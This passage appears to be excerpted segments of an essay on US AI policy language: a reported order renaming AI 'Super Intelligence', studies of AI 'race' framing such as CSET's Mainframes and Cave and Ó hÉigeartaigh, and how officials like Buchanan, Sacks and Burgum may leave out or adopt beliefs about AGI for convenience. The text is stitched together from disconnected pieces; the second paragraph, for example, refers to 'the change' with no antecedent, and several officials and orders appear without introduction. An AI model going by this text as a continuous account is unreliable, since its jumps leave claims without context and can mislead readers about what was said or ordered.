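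AI researchers have used a name to attract support before. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term when John McCarthy and his colleagues used it in a 1955 grant proposal. They needed a label that would tie together several different research problems and appeal to a funder.

The change applies only to the executive branch and does not alter existing laws, regulations or contracts. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence." Representative Ted Lieu of California predicted that Congress would use the new term only for a model that had reached real superintelligence or was close to it. AI companies still often use the word in its older sense, so a document that they and the White House both signed can be ambiguous.

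The federal meaning of "Super Intelligence" may change again. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Only Congress can put a new definition into law. If Congress adopted one that required superhuman abilities, the phrase would become useful evidence again.

Until then, a reader can replace "Super Intelligence" with "AI" in a document and check whether it still describes systems that match or surpass people at most kinds of work. If it does, that description is evidence about the writer's beliefs.

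### Research on race language

Researchers were studying the language of an AI race well before the data-center orders. *Mainframes* (Imbrie, Dunham, Gelles and colleagues, 2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined the framing of AI in more than 4,000 English-language articles over seven years. It found that the number of articles describing AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell because coverage of other aspects of the technology grew faster.

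That study covered articles, not government orders, and it predates ChatGPT, but its result is still a reason to be careful with word counts. The administration repeatedly described AI as a race in its 2025 documents, but it also published many more documents about AI than earlier administrations had. More references to a race do not by themselves show that the idea had become more important relative to others.

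Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race can encourage developers to neglect safety, make it harder for countries to cooperate, and push rivals into the competition that the speaker claims already exists. They based this warning on argument rather than word counts. If they are right, race language is partly a cause of policy. An official who first used it to win support for a power plant could help create a contest with China that later officials feel they have to win.

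### Why stated reasons can mislead

Officials may leave a belief in AGI out of their arguments because other people don't share it. According to Buchanan, his team believed that computing power would become extremely important, but it defended the chip controls with reasons that skeptics would also accept. Those reasons were true, and by his account they were enough. Someone who read only the official justification would learn little about the belief that had brought the policy to the White House.

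The same thing could have happened with data centers. A forecast of AGI by 2028 would have been hard to defend to the climate and labor officials whose agreement Biden's drafters needed. It would also have been a weak basis for a legal order, because a judge can check a utility's demand forecast more easily than a prediction about AGI.

Officials can also cite the urgency of AI to support policies they already wanted. Burgum made his argument for baseload power as part of an administration that had committed to coal much earlier. By contrast, Buchanan, who thought AI progress was accelerating, told ChinaTalk that he had expected the Trump administration to do much better on power, and criticized it for cutting important projects because they were solar. One would expect that complaint from someone who cared more about getting electricity soon than about how it was generated.

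Denying that AGI is near can be just as convenient. Sacks opposed heavy regulation of AI and wanted American companies to sell chips abroad, and both positions are easier to defend if no company is about to build a machine that could outthink everyone else. Both claims in Trump's UN speech were also politically useful to him. The promise of something bigger than the industrial revolution gave him a reason to encourage AI companies, and calling the warnings a hoax gave him a reason not to restrain them.

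Buchanan said the chip controls made sense even without AGI. His account is more credible because it goes against his interests. He advises Anthropic, which benefits when governments expect powerful AI soon, and he takes pride in having recognized AI's importance early, so he could easily have described the controls as preparation for AGI. He did not say that Biden's order on federal sites made sense without AGI.
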